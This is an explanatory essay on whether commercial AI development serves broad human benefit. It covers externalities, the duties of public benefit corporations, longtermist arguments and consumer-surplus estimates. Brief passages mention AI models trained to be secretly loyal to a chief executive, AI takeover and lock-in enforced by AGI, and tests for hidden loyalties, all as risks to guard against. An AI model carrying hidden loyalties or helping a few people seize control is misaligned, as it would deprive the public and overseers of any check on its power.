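# Steering advanced AI toward broad benefit rather than profit: the main views and the obstacles

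## What "broad benefit" and "commercial objectives" mean

Advanced AI is artificial intelligence able to do most valuable intellectual work at least as well as people. Writers also call it transformative AI, artificial general intelligence (AGI) or, if they mean something well beyond human ability, superintelligence. The companies trying to build it include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of them describe their purpose in charitable terms. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), for example, gives the company's mission as "ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". These companies also sell products, answer to investors and compete for customers. People in the field disagree about how far this commercial activity achieves the stated aim, and about what to do where it does not.

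Broad benefit means good outcomes spread across humanity, including people who are neither customers nor owners of an AI company. Some writers also include future generations. Commercial objectives are what a company's investors ordinarily look for, such as revenue, profit and a rising share price. The two overlap a good deal.

### What a frontier developer sells

A frontier developer is a company or institute that trains the most capable AI models of its time. It earns most of its income by letting people use them. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's finance chief, Friar (2026), says the company earns money from subscriptions for individuals and workplaces, usage-priced access for other firms' software, and advertising and shopping inside ChatGPT. Friar puts annualised revenue at $2 billion in 2023 and more than $20 billion in 2025.

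Profit usually tracks customers' benefit because customers can refuse to pay. A business that spends $1,000 on a model's work presumably values the work at more than that, and it can switch if a rival offers the same work for $500. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), one chief executive called the risk of business customers switching to cheaper models "existential". A developer facing that risk has to keep its products useful or cut its prices, both of which benefit customers.

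The same pressure applies to safety, up to a point. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the standard reasoning that buyers will pay less for a product they know is dangerous, and that the seller also risks its reputation and a lawsuit. But this works only if buyers can judge the danger, and few customers can assess a large neural network. Its developer may not be able to measure the risk either. So the link between profit and benefit is imperfect even between a company and its customers.

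### Why profit may not track everyone's benefit

Economists give three standard reasons why a company can serve its customers well and still fail other people. The best known is the externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and so isn't reflected in the firm's profit. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) traces the idea to the economist Arthur Pigou, who used factory smoke as an example in 1920. The paper's main example is data centres. In Ohio, a utility told households to expect a $27 increase in their electricity bills in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres. However, economists do not usually consider a price rise caused by extra demand a market failure. A clearer case is when a utility builds for data-centre demand that never arrives and then, with the regulator's approval, charges other customers for the cost.

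Other externalities of AI are harder to price. Askell and colleagues mention defendants, who are harmed by a biased risk-scoring tool that the courts buy, and future generations, who cannot penalise today's companies. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models security breaches formally. In its model, when outsiders bear part of the loss from a breach, the firm never deploys less AI than would be best for society, and it may deploy more.

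A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that is impractical to withhold from people who do not pay. Basic science is the usual example. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a method for testing whether models are safe costs $10 million to develop and would save each of 20 developers $2 million. The method is worth $40 million in total, but no developer would gain by paying for it alone, and once someone publishes it, the others can use it for free. Companies do publish such work, for reputation or out of conviction, but they will produce too little of it if profit is their only motive.

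Unequal purchasing power is a different kind of problem because it can arise even in a market with no externalities. Markets weigh what people want by what they can pay. A tutoring system that would transform a child's schooling brings in no revenue if the family has no money, while a minor convenience for a bank may bring in a great deal. Friar acknowledged this at Davos in January 2026 when she said that OpenAI's mission was "not for the benefit of humanity who can pay", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as 'Strong Business Model'* (2026). OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) describes the company's response, which was to introduce advertising and a cheaper tier, at $8 a month in the United States. Advertising brings in people who pay nothing, but it still somewhat favors wealthier users, since advertisers will generally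 pay more to reach people with money to spend.

### An example: releasing a model six months early

An externality can make a profitable decision harmful. In an example with invented numbers, a developer can release a new model now or spend six more months testing it. Releasing it now earns the developer an extra $2 billion, and its customers gain a further $1 billion from having the model sooner. Skipping the tests also adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that would cost outsiders $5 trillion. The expected cost to outsiders is therefore $5 billion, which exceeds the $3 billion that the developer and its customers gain.

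The expected loss to outsiders is the probability times the damage, or 0.001 × $5 trillion = $5 billion. Early release is therefore worth $2 billion + $1 billion − $5 billion = −$2 billion to society as a whole. It is worth $2 billion to the developer, so a developer that considers only its own gains and losses will release early.

Governments have three main ways to change that choice, and the table gives the developer's position under each.

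| Measure | Cost the developer expects | Its gain from early release | Its choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | +$2 billion | Release |
| Tax of $5 billion on early release | $5 billion | −$3 billion | Wait |
| Liability for all damage, but the developer can pay only $100 billion | $0.1 billion | +$1.9 billion | Release |
| Liability for all damage, with insurance for the full $5 trillion | $5 billion | −$3 billion | Wait |
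| Rule requiring the six months of tests | Not applicable | Not available | Wait |

Any tax above $2 billion would stop this particular release. Pigou's approach sets the tax at $5 billion, the expected harm to outsiders, so a developer who stood to gain $7 billion could still pay it and go ahead, and society would be better off on net. Liability fails in the third row because a company cannot pay out more than it has, so liability would deter this developer only if the developer had more than $2 trillion to lose. Askell and colleagues argue more generally that if a company's ability to pay caps what a catastrophe can cost it, the company will probably give catastrophes too little weight.

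A rule avoids the problem of payment, but the regulator then has to know that the tests are worth the delay. If the added chance of an accident were one in two thousand, the expected loss would fall to $2.5 billion and early release would leave society $0.5 billion better off, but both the rule and the $5 billion tax would prevent it. In this example, early release is worthwhile only if the added chance is below 0.06 per cent, and nobody can measure the risk of an unprecedented accident that precisely. Faivre and Cen accept that corrective taxes need information of this kind, which governments often lack. Early release might also teach people about smaller harms in time to correct them, provided that the developer can withdraw the model.

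The basic result also holds in more elaborate models. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study how fast an economy should adopt a risky new technology when people learn about its dangers over time. They find that the best path is gradual, and that unregulated firms depart from it when they do not bear all the damage.

The example also assumes a developer that cares only about money, whereas real directors may well want to wait. Askell and colleagues use the same assumption as a worst case, but say they do not find it plausible and warn that treating companies as if it were true can be self-fulfilling.

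### Fiduciary duty and three kinds of organisation

Company law affects whether directors may wait and give up the $2 billion. Directors and trustees have a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act for those they serve and not for themselves. Its two main parts are care, which means informing themselves before deciding, and loyalty, which means keeping their private interests out of the decision. Whom they serve depends on the kind of organisation.

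A nonprofit has no shareholders. It can charge for its work and run a surplus, but it cannot pay that surplus out to owners, and its directors must use its assets for its stated purpose. In the United States, state attorneys general are mainly responsible for enforcing these rules. The directors of a nonprofit AI laboratory could delay a release without answering to any investor. But a nonprofit cannot sell shares to raise money, and training frontier models costs more than most donors will give.

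The directors of an ordinary corporation chiefly serve its shareholders. Akin Gump's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* (2013), a law firm's note, describes their traditional duty as maximising stockholder value. Delaware law governs most large American companies. Directors have considerable discretion day to day, because courts seldom second-guess a board that can argue that caution pays in the long run. They have less when the company is up for sale. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. He says that even if the directors had thought Musk the wrong person to police public debate, refusing his offer would have breached their duty because it was so far above their advisers' valuation.

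Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, a public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a specific public benefit named in its charter. OpenAI and Anthropic are both PBCs. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, gives its public benefit as "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". A PBC must report to its shareholders on its public benefit at least every two years. The directors owe no duty to the people who are meant to benefit, so those people cannot enforce the balancing requirement. Only shareholders can sue over it, and they must hold at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2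 million worth if that is less.

Delaware's Court of Chancery first ruled on these duties on July 29, 2026. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026) reports that shareholders sued after a private PBC raised money on terms that would increase two investors' combined stake from about 25 per cent of its stock to nearly 85 per cent. The court dismissed the claims. It held that PBC directors who sell control, unlike directors of an ordinary corporation, do not have to aim only for the best price. It also applied the statute's protection for balancing decisions that are informed, disinterested and not so unreasonable that no sensible person would approve them. On this reading, a PBC's board could choose the six-month delay with little legal risk, and it could probably choose early release just as safely.

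### How the aim entered public statements

OpenAI's founders announced it on December 11, 2015 as a nonprofit. OpenAI (2015) wrote that its goal was to develop AI in the way most likely to benefit all of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The founders aimed to "build value for everyone rather than shareholders", encourage researchers to publish, and share any patents with the world. In economic terms, they proposed to produce public goods with money from donors, who had committed $1 billion. They also wanted AI to be as widely distributed "as is possible safely", in the original wording that Conn (2015) reproduced the same day in *OpenAI Announced*. The version now on OpenAI's website omits "safely". OpenAI later took on investors, and its legal form has changed more than once since.

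In January 2017, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, held a conference at Asilomar in California. *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (Future of Life Institute, 2017) recounts that the institute's staff had collected current opinions about how to manage AI and tried to condense them into a set of principles. The result was the institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), a list of 23 principles that some 1,200 AI and robotics researchers have signed. Three of them concern broad benefit. Principle 14, "Shared Benefit", is that AI technologies should benefit and empower as many people as possible. Principle 15, "Shared Prosperity", is that the wealth AI creates should go to all of humanity. Principle 23, "Common Good", is that superintelligence should serve widely shared ethical ideals and be "for the benefit of all humanity rather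 than one state or organization". It closely follows a principle of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's.

Supporters take these short sentences to imply more than they state. The psychologist Joshua Greene told Conn (2018), in *AI Should Provide a Shared Benefit for as Many People as Possible*, that the point of principle 14 was to tell whoever got the technology first, before anyone knew who that would be, "It's not yours." John Havens, who led an ethics programme at the engineers' association IEEE, wanted to make explicit that the benefit should not depend on what people can afford. The philosopher Patrick Lin was more doubtful. Benefiting as many people as possible is a consequentialist standard, one that judges actions by their results, and Lin pointed out that it might permit severe harm to a few people if enough others gained.

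### Safety, distribution and who decides

Statements of this kind mix three questions that are better kept separate: whether the technology will cause great harm, how its gains should be distributed, and who has the authority to decide such things. In the release example, the added risk of an accident is a question of safety, where the extra $2 billion goes is a question of distribution, and who may accept the risk on behalf of outsiders is a question of authority.

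Making AI safe, sharing the income from it and giving the public a say in it are separate problems, and solving one does not solve the others. A company could build a system that harms nobody and keep nearly all the income. A government could tax that income and pay every citizen a share while the system remained dangerous. A small board could handle both problems well without anyone outside it having a say. The Asilomar list has separate entries for safety (principles 5, 6 and 21) and for human control and the health of civic institutions (16 and 17), but none of them settles who interprets the list. *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency* notes that "shared prosperity" could mean subsistence payments for people who lose their jobs to AI alongside enormous wealth for others, and that without transparency the public has to trust technology elites to resolve such ambiguities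 reasonably.

Proponents of five views on how to reach broad benefit weigh these questions differently. Longtermists, who hold that improving the far future is a key moral priority, want superintelligence developed for the common good and care most about avoiding irreversible mistakes. Defenders of commercial development expect sales, competition and falling prices to spread the benefits of AI more widely than a planned alternative would. The founders of mission-bound companies argue that cautious developers should work at the frontier, under legal arrangements that let them put the mission ahead of profit. Supporters of advance commitments want AI companies to promise now, before anyone knows which will win, to give away a share of any extremely large profits. Advocates of public direction think private companies should not make these decisions at all, and want governments to steer the technology,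 build it in public laboratories or halt it.

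## The longtermist case for developing AI for the common good

Longtermists give priority to the far future because most of the people who could ever live would live then. They therefore think AI developed for broad benefit must also benefit those future people. They also think advanced AI could determine how the whole future goes, and that a profit-driven company has almost no reason to care whether that future goes well.

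### From the size of the future to the limits of profit

The argument starts with how many people could live in the future. If people stayed on Earth and kept having about 130 million babies a year, the next 100,000 years would bring 13 trillion births, or about 1,600 for every person alive today. Settling space would allow far more births. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) gives estimates that self-replicating spacecraft could reach between 10^18 and 10^20 stars, which could support roughly 10^35 human lives if no other civilisation is using them. The figure rises to 10^58 or more if minds can run on computers.

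Longtermists also think AI could permanently set the course of this future within a lifetime, either through extinction or through lock-in, a state in which some values, rulers or institutions become very hard to change for a very long time. *AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AGI would make it possible to preserve a detailed set of goals, and to run institutions that competently pursue them, for millions and plausibly trillions of years.

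*Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, explains how a dominant government could do this. The government would train an AGI to understand and enforce a constitution, give it command of the police and the army's robots, and store copies of it in several places. It would also periodically reload the original version to check that the working copies had not drifted from their purpose. The essay compares this to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the American constitution means.

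No ruler or creed has ever permanently stopped a civilisation from changing, which gives some reason to doubt that AI could make this possible. Forethought replies that past rulers died, could not choose their successors' values and faced continual new inventions and foreign rivals. Advanced AI could remove all of these limits. Forethought's essay predicts that the variance in the future's value will shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. This estimate is a personal judgement, and it assumes that AGI is reasonably likely to arrive within the lifetimes of people alive today.

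Companies seeking profit have almost no financial reason to consider future generations, who can neither buy from them nor penalise them. A company's distant earnings affect its share price, but investors discount them heavily. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, $1 billion of profit a century from now is worth about $73,000 today, and most of the value of a good future would never become company profit at all. A profitable AI product may well improve the long-run future, but its maker would earn much the same if it did not. Longtermists conclude that developers need an aim other than profit.

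### Bostrom's common good principle

The best-known version of this aim is the "common good principle" in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which holds that superintelligence should be developed only to serve all of humanity and widely shared ethical ideals. The last of the Asilomar principles closely follows it. Bostrom defends the principle on both moral and self-interested grounds.

The moral reason is fairness. Anyone who builds superintelligence puts everybody at risk, including people who never agreed to it, so everybody should get a share of the gains. Bostrom and colleagues later gave the example of a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI but would still bear the risk.

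The self-interested reason to share the gains from advanced AI is that they could be too large for anyone to need all of them. If the observable universe is as empty of other life as it looks, it has more than one unclaimed galaxy for every person alive. Most people would rather have one galaxy for certain than a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion galaxies, although the expected number is the same. AI projects would also have less reason to race each other if they all promised to share.

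Bostrom admits that the appeal to self-interest will not persuade everyone. Some people want to be richer than everybody else, however rich they already are. A utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, would value a billion galaxies a billion times as much as one. The appeal therefore works better on an ordinary selfish investor than on a utilitarian with firm ideas about what to do with the galaxies. This is a problem for longtermists who use the argument, since utilitarian reasoning is common among them.

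The principle allows commercial reward. A company could pay its shareholders ordinary profits and promise to share only those above a very high ceiling, an idea known as the Windfall Clause. Bostrom has since proposed open investment in AI companies. He wanted developers to adopt the principle early, because a front-runner has less reason to agree to it. He thought a vague version would do as a start, but someone would eventually have to turn it into "specific verifiable requirements".

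### Twelve desirable features

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom and colleagues ask how superintelligence should change the policies people already favour, without arguing for one ethical theory. For example, someone who cares only a little about economic equality today might have reason to care more if machines did nearly all the work and their owners received the income. They arrive at 12 desiderata, or desirable features, under four headings.

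| Heading | Desiderata | Why superintelligence makes them more pressing |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Fast progress towards safe superintelligence; effective safety methods; emergency measures if global cooperation fails; an orderly transition | The possible gains and losses are both far larger than usual |
| Allocation | Some benefit for everyone who bears the risk; a small share of resources for causes that people oppose only because of their cost; no needless upheaval in who holds wealth and power | The risk falls on everyone, and great wealth makes generosity cheap |
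| Population | No mistreatment of digital minds that can suffer; coordinated decisions about creating new beings | People could copy digital minds cheaply and in vast numbers |
| Process | Wise and technically competent decision-makers; the ability to act quickly, or to slow AI down; rules that can adapt | Events may move faster than treaties, and familiar rules may stop working |

Some of these go well beyond what companies usually mean by benefit. A digital mind is an AI system or simulated person that might have experiences or interests of its own. If such minds could vote, anyone with enough computers could win an election by copying a supporter many times.

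Generosity would be cheap in a much larger economy. Paying each of the 7.6 billion people alive in 2018 an income of $40,000 a year would cost about $300 trillion, or 5 per cent of a world economy of $6 quadrillion. Reaching that size, 50 to 75 times that of the 2017 economy, would take about six doublings. At the past century's rate of one doubling of income per person every 35 years, that would take about two centuries, but the economist Robin Hanson expects the economy to double every year or even every month once machines match human intelligence. Bostrom and colleagues argue that in such a world, whether the rich give anything at all matters more than how generous they are. The pursuit of profit alone does not ensure that a company will give even a small share.

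### Survival multiplied by flourishing

Longtermists who write about AI have mostly focused on preventing extinction or a takeover by AI. Forethought's *Better Futures* series, written mostly by the philosopher William MacAskill, argues that this leaves out most of what is at stake. *Introducing Better Futures* (2025) divides the problem into surviving and flourishing. Surviving (S) is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe this century that would destroy almost all the future's value. Flourishing (F) is how good the future will be on average if humanity survives, as a fraction of the best future it could feasibly reach. The expected value of the future is roughly S × F.

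The series suggests 80 per cent for S and 10 per cent for F, which makes the expected value 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Making survival certain would raise it to 0.1, a gain of 0.02. Making the future as good as possible, with the risk of catastrophe unchanged, would raise it to 0.8, a gain of 0.72, or 36 times as much. Raising F from just 10 to 12.5 per cent would do as much good as eliminating the risk of catastrophe.

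Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), a supplement to the series, considers other values.

| S | F | Gain from certain survival | Gain from the best feasible future | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.175 | 0.325 | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 361 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 9,801 |

The supplement adds that a world that needs saving is probably badly run. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19 per cent and a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1 per cent and a 38 per cent risk. If someone prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95 per cent chance that the world is badly run. The future they have saved is therefore worth, on average, only 1.9 per cent of the best feasible one, compared with an average of 10 per cent across the two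 cases.

This argument depends almost entirely on F, the value of the future if we survive as a share of the best possible, being low. Forethought thinks it is, because a future that most people would call a utopia might still be far worse than the best one available. But F could be high if people who survive tend to reach good values eventually, or can trade their way to an outcome that suits most of them. If S, the chance of survival, is 0.8 and F is 0.9, guaranteeing survival would add 0.18 to expected value and making the future perfect would add only 0.08, so longtermists would be right to give priority to survival, as they usually do.

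It is also unclear whether anyone can do much about F. Forethought estimates that flourishing is about 100 times as large a problem as survival, 10 to 100 times as neglected, and 10 to 100 times harder to make progress on. If the last two factors cancel out, as the supplement suggests, flourishing should be about 100 times as pressing. Yet the supplement concludes only that it is "at least in the same ballpark", which suggests that Forethought has limited confidence in the figures. That caution seems wise, since Forethought calls at least one of them a guess.

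### What Forethought proposes

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) lists possible actions and warns that many may prove misguided or even harmful. Most would keep options open or prevent a few people from gaining too much power. Governments could buy military AI from several suppliers, so that no one company's systems run the army, and developers could test their models for secret loyalty to an individual. Countries could agree not to claim resources in space for now. Legislators could make new laws and institutions expire unless renewed. Forethought also wants governments to slow AI development if AI starts to improve itself very quickly, and wants people to begin discussing what rights digital minds should have.

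The main concern with superintelligence is who controls it. If AI did nearly all the world's work, whoever controlled it would have something like the power of a world government. Forethought therefore prefers an international project, or a single country where many institutions share power, over a company without strong outside checks. Developers should also give their models good values, not just make them obedient, because politicians and executives will rely on AI for advice, and a good adviser sometimes disagrees with them.

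Forethought expects commercial incentives to hinder the development of AI for the common good. It predicts that companies are unlikely to build models that question accepted moral views, because they want models to make predictable and uncontroversial moral judgements. Companies also have a financial reason to train models not to ask for rights, since a model with rights might own itself and keep some of its earnings.

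### Whether the aim can guide a company

The goal to "benefit humanity" gives little guidance. In the Future of Life Institute's *Shared Benefit Principle* (2018), Patrick Lin calls ethics "squishy" and says it is hard to turn rights and duties into numbers that people can trade off. The 12 desiderata proposed by Bostrom and colleagues are more specific, but they still conflict. For example, a manager could cite fast progress as a reason to release a model six months early, while a colleague could cite safety as a reason to wait. Bostrom and colleagues do not say which should take priority, and they leave concrete proposals to later research.

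Longtermists can reply that the common good principle may rule out some actions without ranking all the others. A developer that trained its models to be secretly loyal to its chief executive, for example, would clearly violate it. Forethought also argues that people can work towards the best future without describing it. They can aim instead for what MacAskill calls viatopia, a state from which society can guide itself to a very good outcome. In a viatopia the risk of catastrophe would be low, many moral views could thrive, and people would make major decisions thoughtfully. This aim helps with the largest choices, such as whether to hand control of superintelligence to one person, but not much with smaller ones, such as when to release a model.

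### Whether a few people would speak for humanity

One worry about longtermism is that a small group proposes to act on behalf of everyone who will ever live. The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism* describes longtermists as a "small, well-funded, and stealthily influential movement" based at Oxford. The emergency measures that Bostrom and colleagues have in mind add to the worry, because they could include a single world authority or intensive global surveillance.

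Forethought gives a reason why one decision-maker might be better than many. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a great future depends on getting two issues right. If two independent groups each handle one issue and have a 50 per cent chance of getting it right, both will succeed 25 per cent of the time. A single ruler who has a 40 per cent chance of getting both right, and otherwise gets both wrong, is less likely to get any given issue right but more likely to bring about the great future. Forethought warns against acting on this argument, because people who seek power provoke resistance and tend to overestimate how well they would use it. It recommends arguing in public and spreading power more widely.

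Bostrom worries about letting a few people choose because he thinks present moral beliefs are probably wrong in serious ways. In the sixteenth century, Parisians burned cats for entertainment. He discusses coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Under it, a superintelligence would act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up closer together. It would act only where those wishes broadly agree, and its programmers' wishes would count for no more than anyone else's. Bostrom suggests that a member of the Taliban and a Swedish humanist could both accept this, since each expects better-informed people to share his or her views. They cannot both be right, however, so one or both might reject the result. The programmers would also have to decide at the start whose wishes to include, and it is hard to see how they could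 do that without favouring someone.

### The long reflection

A less exotic answer is the long reflection, which MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord have promoted. MacAskill's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* describes it as a stable state of the world in which people are safe from calamity and can debate what kind of society would flourish most. People would put off irreversible decisions, such as who gets the resources of other star systems, until they had thought them through.

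This would deal with both previous objections. A company would only have to help the world reach the reflection with its options open, which it could do without knowing what the best future is. MacAskill compares humanity to a teenager who doesn't know what to do in life but knows that a good education will help. And since the public would make the final choice, neither the company nor a group of philosophers would have to speak for everyone.

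Critics doubt that anyone could get countries and companies to hold back for a long time, because each could gain by going ahead and people have rarely cooperated on that scale. Forethought acknowledges that if the United States slowed AI development, China could speed up. But it is more hopeful than the critics. It thinks that few political leaders would want an economy that doubles every six months, and that spies would probably notice if the other side cheated.

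A government strong enough to enforce the reflection would itself be dangerous. MacAskill (2025) warns in *Bootstrapping to viatopia* that if the leaders of a world government could entrench their power for a few years, they might use the time to make it permanent. One reader in *Superintelligence 28*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book, similarly argued that everyone would support the common good principle in advance, but that a party that gained the lead would probably not share.

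Reflection may not lead to agreement either. People with very different outlooks already value health, wealth and autonomy, but Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* argues that this shows only limited agreement. Health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose, so people can want both and still disagree about what to do with a galaxy. MacAskill now presents the long reflection as one possible form of viatopia. Another is a "grand bargain" that would divide the universe's resources among different value systems.

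These doubts count most against an indefinite worldwide pause. Smaller steps in the same direction have worked. The countries that founded Intelsat, the first global satellite communications network, began with interim agreements and started negotiating permanent ones five years later. Forethought notes that the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

### Present harms and uncertain forecasts

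Critics also say that longtermism draws money and attention away from people who need help now. A donor who pays for AI safety research could have fed starving people instead. According to The New Republic, longtermists hold that the highest duty is to improve the odds of humanity's long-term survival, "however slightly", and multiplying even a tiny chance by a number like 10^35 does favour that conclusion. One chance in a trillion of saving 10^35 lives comes to 10^23 lives in expectation, more than any programme for the living could save, but nobody can tell whether an action really has a one-in-a-trillion chance of success or none at all.

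The forecasts are open to question too. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, commented in *Superintelligence 28* that many of Bostrom's proposals depend on AI being easy to improve rapidly. If progress is slower, governments have more time to notice mistakes and lock-in is less likely. Bostrom and colleagues avoid the issue by assuming superintelligence.

Longtermists reply that the case for caution does not depend on the far future. The Global Priorities Institute's research agenda, *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence*, notes that ordinary cost-benefit reasoning might justify a focus on the largest risks. Forethought calculates that avoiding a 0.1 percentage point risk of a catastrophe that would kill everyone in the United States is worth more than $1 trillion to Americans now alive, because the American government values preventing one death at about $10 million.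 A developer that added that much risk would impose an externality of the same size, even without counting future people. Longtermists can also accept special obligations to the present generation, as Forethought does.

This is a good reply about survival but a much weaker one about flourishing, because, as Forethought concedes, hardly anyone is willing to pay for the best use of resources outside the solar system. Someone who rejects longtermism therefore still has strong reasons to want AI developers to be careful, but few reasons to want them to plan how those distant resources will be used. They do have reason to want to prevent an AI-enabled dictatorship, since people alive today would have to live under it.

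## The case that commercial development brings broad benefit

Defenders of commercial development start with the benefits to people alive today. They argue that a company selling AI to customers who can refuse it will usually benefit those customers more than itself, whatever its directors intend. Each customer decides what is worth having, so nobody has to work out what is best for humanity. If they are right, there is much less reason to worry that a small group would choose for everyone.

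### How little innovators keep

The usual evidence is an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004). When an invention lowers a firm's costs, the firm can keep the saving as extra profit or pass it on in lower prices. Nordhaus compared productivity growth with profits and prices in American businesses outside farming from 1948 to 2001. He counted only profit above the normal return on capital as the innovators' share.

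He estimated that innovators at first kept about 7 per cent of the gain from a new technology, and judged that this share shrank by about 20 per cent a year as rivals caught up. An innovator whose invention saves the economy $100 million a year would keep $7 million in the first year and about $1 million in the tenth. Innovators kept about 2.2 per cent of the total gain over the life of the technology.

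The 2.2 per cent figure is an average, and some innovators kept far more. It counts all productivity growth as innovation, including growth from public research. It leaves out pollution and other harms to outsiders, and does not show how rich and poor customers divided the gains. AI companies might also keep more than past innovators if their rivals could not catch up, although even the initial 7 per cent would leave 93 per cent for everyone else. But if AI added $100 trillion to the world's wealth, 2.2 per cent of it would be $2.2 trillion, enough to give the owners of a few companies great political influence.

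### What users gain from AI

The most detailed estimates for AI come from Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026). In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, they measure consumer surplus, the difference between what a product is worth to its users and what they pay for it. In two surveys, they asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month for a sum of money. Each person was offered one of seven sums between $1 and $500, chosen at random. The share of people who refused each sum gives a demand curve, and the area under it is the average value of a month's access.

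| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 1,491 | 1,908 |
| Average value of a month's access | $98 | $124.50 |
| Value to the median user | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| American users aged 18 to 64 | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Consumer surplus per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

The last row is the average value times the number of users times 12. Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?* updates the total to $183 billion for July 2026. The growth since March came from new users, since the value per user fell slightly.

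The sellers took in much less. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes an earlier estimate by Collis and Brynjolfsson that put the American consumer surplus in 2024 at $97 billion. The four main sellers' American revenue from generative AI was about $7 billion, or roughly 7 per cent of the surplus and revenue combined, and their profit was smaller still. For 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues use a worldwide revenue figure of $14.2 billion, which leaves out business customers. It probably understates AI companies' total revenue, since OpenAI alone reported more than $20 billion in annualised revenue that year.

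The surplus is less certain than the totals suggest. The typical user would give up AI for a month in return for the price of a cheap lunch, but about 12 per cent of respondents refused even $500. The calculation values their access at exactly $500, so they account for about $60 of the $124.50 average. Some of them may really need more than $500, but the offer was hypothetical, so they gave up no money by refusing it. Leaving their value out altogether would still give a surplus of about $89 billion a year, so the basic finding holds.

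The gains seem to be fairly broad among people who use AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the value people placed on access did not differ significantly between those with and without a college degree, or between urban and rural residents, and was only weakly related to income. Frequent users valued access most, and men, older people and Asian Americans valued it more than others did.

### How competition spreads access

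Sellers pass on so much of the value because their customers have alternatives. Suppose, for illustration, that answering a question costs a company 1 cent and the answer is worth 50 cents to the user. A monopolist could charge nearly 50 cents. Once a rival has a model about as good, each company can take the other's customers by charging a little less, so the price falls towards 1 cent. If better chips or software then halve the cost, competition pushes the price down again.

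The market for chatbots looks competitive in this sense. The average user in the March 2026 survey used 2.6 different AI products, and about three-quarters had no paid subscription. Users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude did not differ significantly in how much they valued access to AI, which suggests that many could switch without losing much. The share of American adults using generative AI has also risen quickly, from 45 per cent in August 2024 to 56 per cent in November 2025.

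These figures cover one rich country, though, and 44 per cent of its adults were still not using AI. Low prices may also not last if they depend on investors covering losses now in the hope of large profits later.

### Bostrom's open global investment model

Cheap access lets people use AI but gives them no share in the companies and no say in what they build. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) suggests widening both by letting people and governments all over the world buy shares in the private companies that would develop AGI under government regulation. He regards the present situation as an imperfect version of this model. He offers the model for comparison with other proposals, without strong conviction that it is best.

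His main example is a publicly listed American company, "AGI Corp". Individuals, pension funds, charities and foreign governments would buy its shares, perhaps with a limit of 20 per cent for any one country. Some shares would carry extra votes, and the company could reserve these for citizens of countries that accept a common framework for responsible AI. Its board would meet more often than most and have more resources for internal oversight. The American government could forbid unsafe products or halt the development of more advanced models, but would promise not to nationalise the company or tax away its profits. To make that promise harder to break, the company could put some data centres abroad. Foreign governments might also hold cryptographic keys that would let a large enough group of them shut down the data centres in America.

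The model could have one such company or several. With one, governments would help it get ahead, for instance by letting it buy up its competitors and restricting their access to chips. Bostrom does not choose between the two versions.

He compares the model with three public alternatives. The first is a national project like the Manhattan Project, which built the American atomic bomb. The second is an international laboratory run jointly by its member countries, like CERN, the European centre for particle physics. The third is an international consortium like Intelsat, in which member countries invested and voted roughly in proportion to their stakes.

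| | Open global investment | National project | CERN for AGI | Intelsat for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | Investors in any country | One government | Member governments | Member governments, by investment |
| Funding | Mostly private | Public | Public | Mostly public |
| Appeal to other countries | A share of profits and some votes | Little | Joint control | A share of profits and official status |
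| Main difficulty | Wealth decides who owns shares | It excludes everyone abroad | Slow to set up and hard to keep secure | Slow to set up and costly for members |

#### Why it might be more feasible

Open global investment needs no treaty and little public money, and the people who now run and finance AI companies would probably prefer it to losing their businesses. It could also reduce rivalry between countries. A Chinese investor who owned part of an American developer would benefit from its success. Bostrom thinks this might make China's own projects less urgent, though he does not expect China to abandon them.

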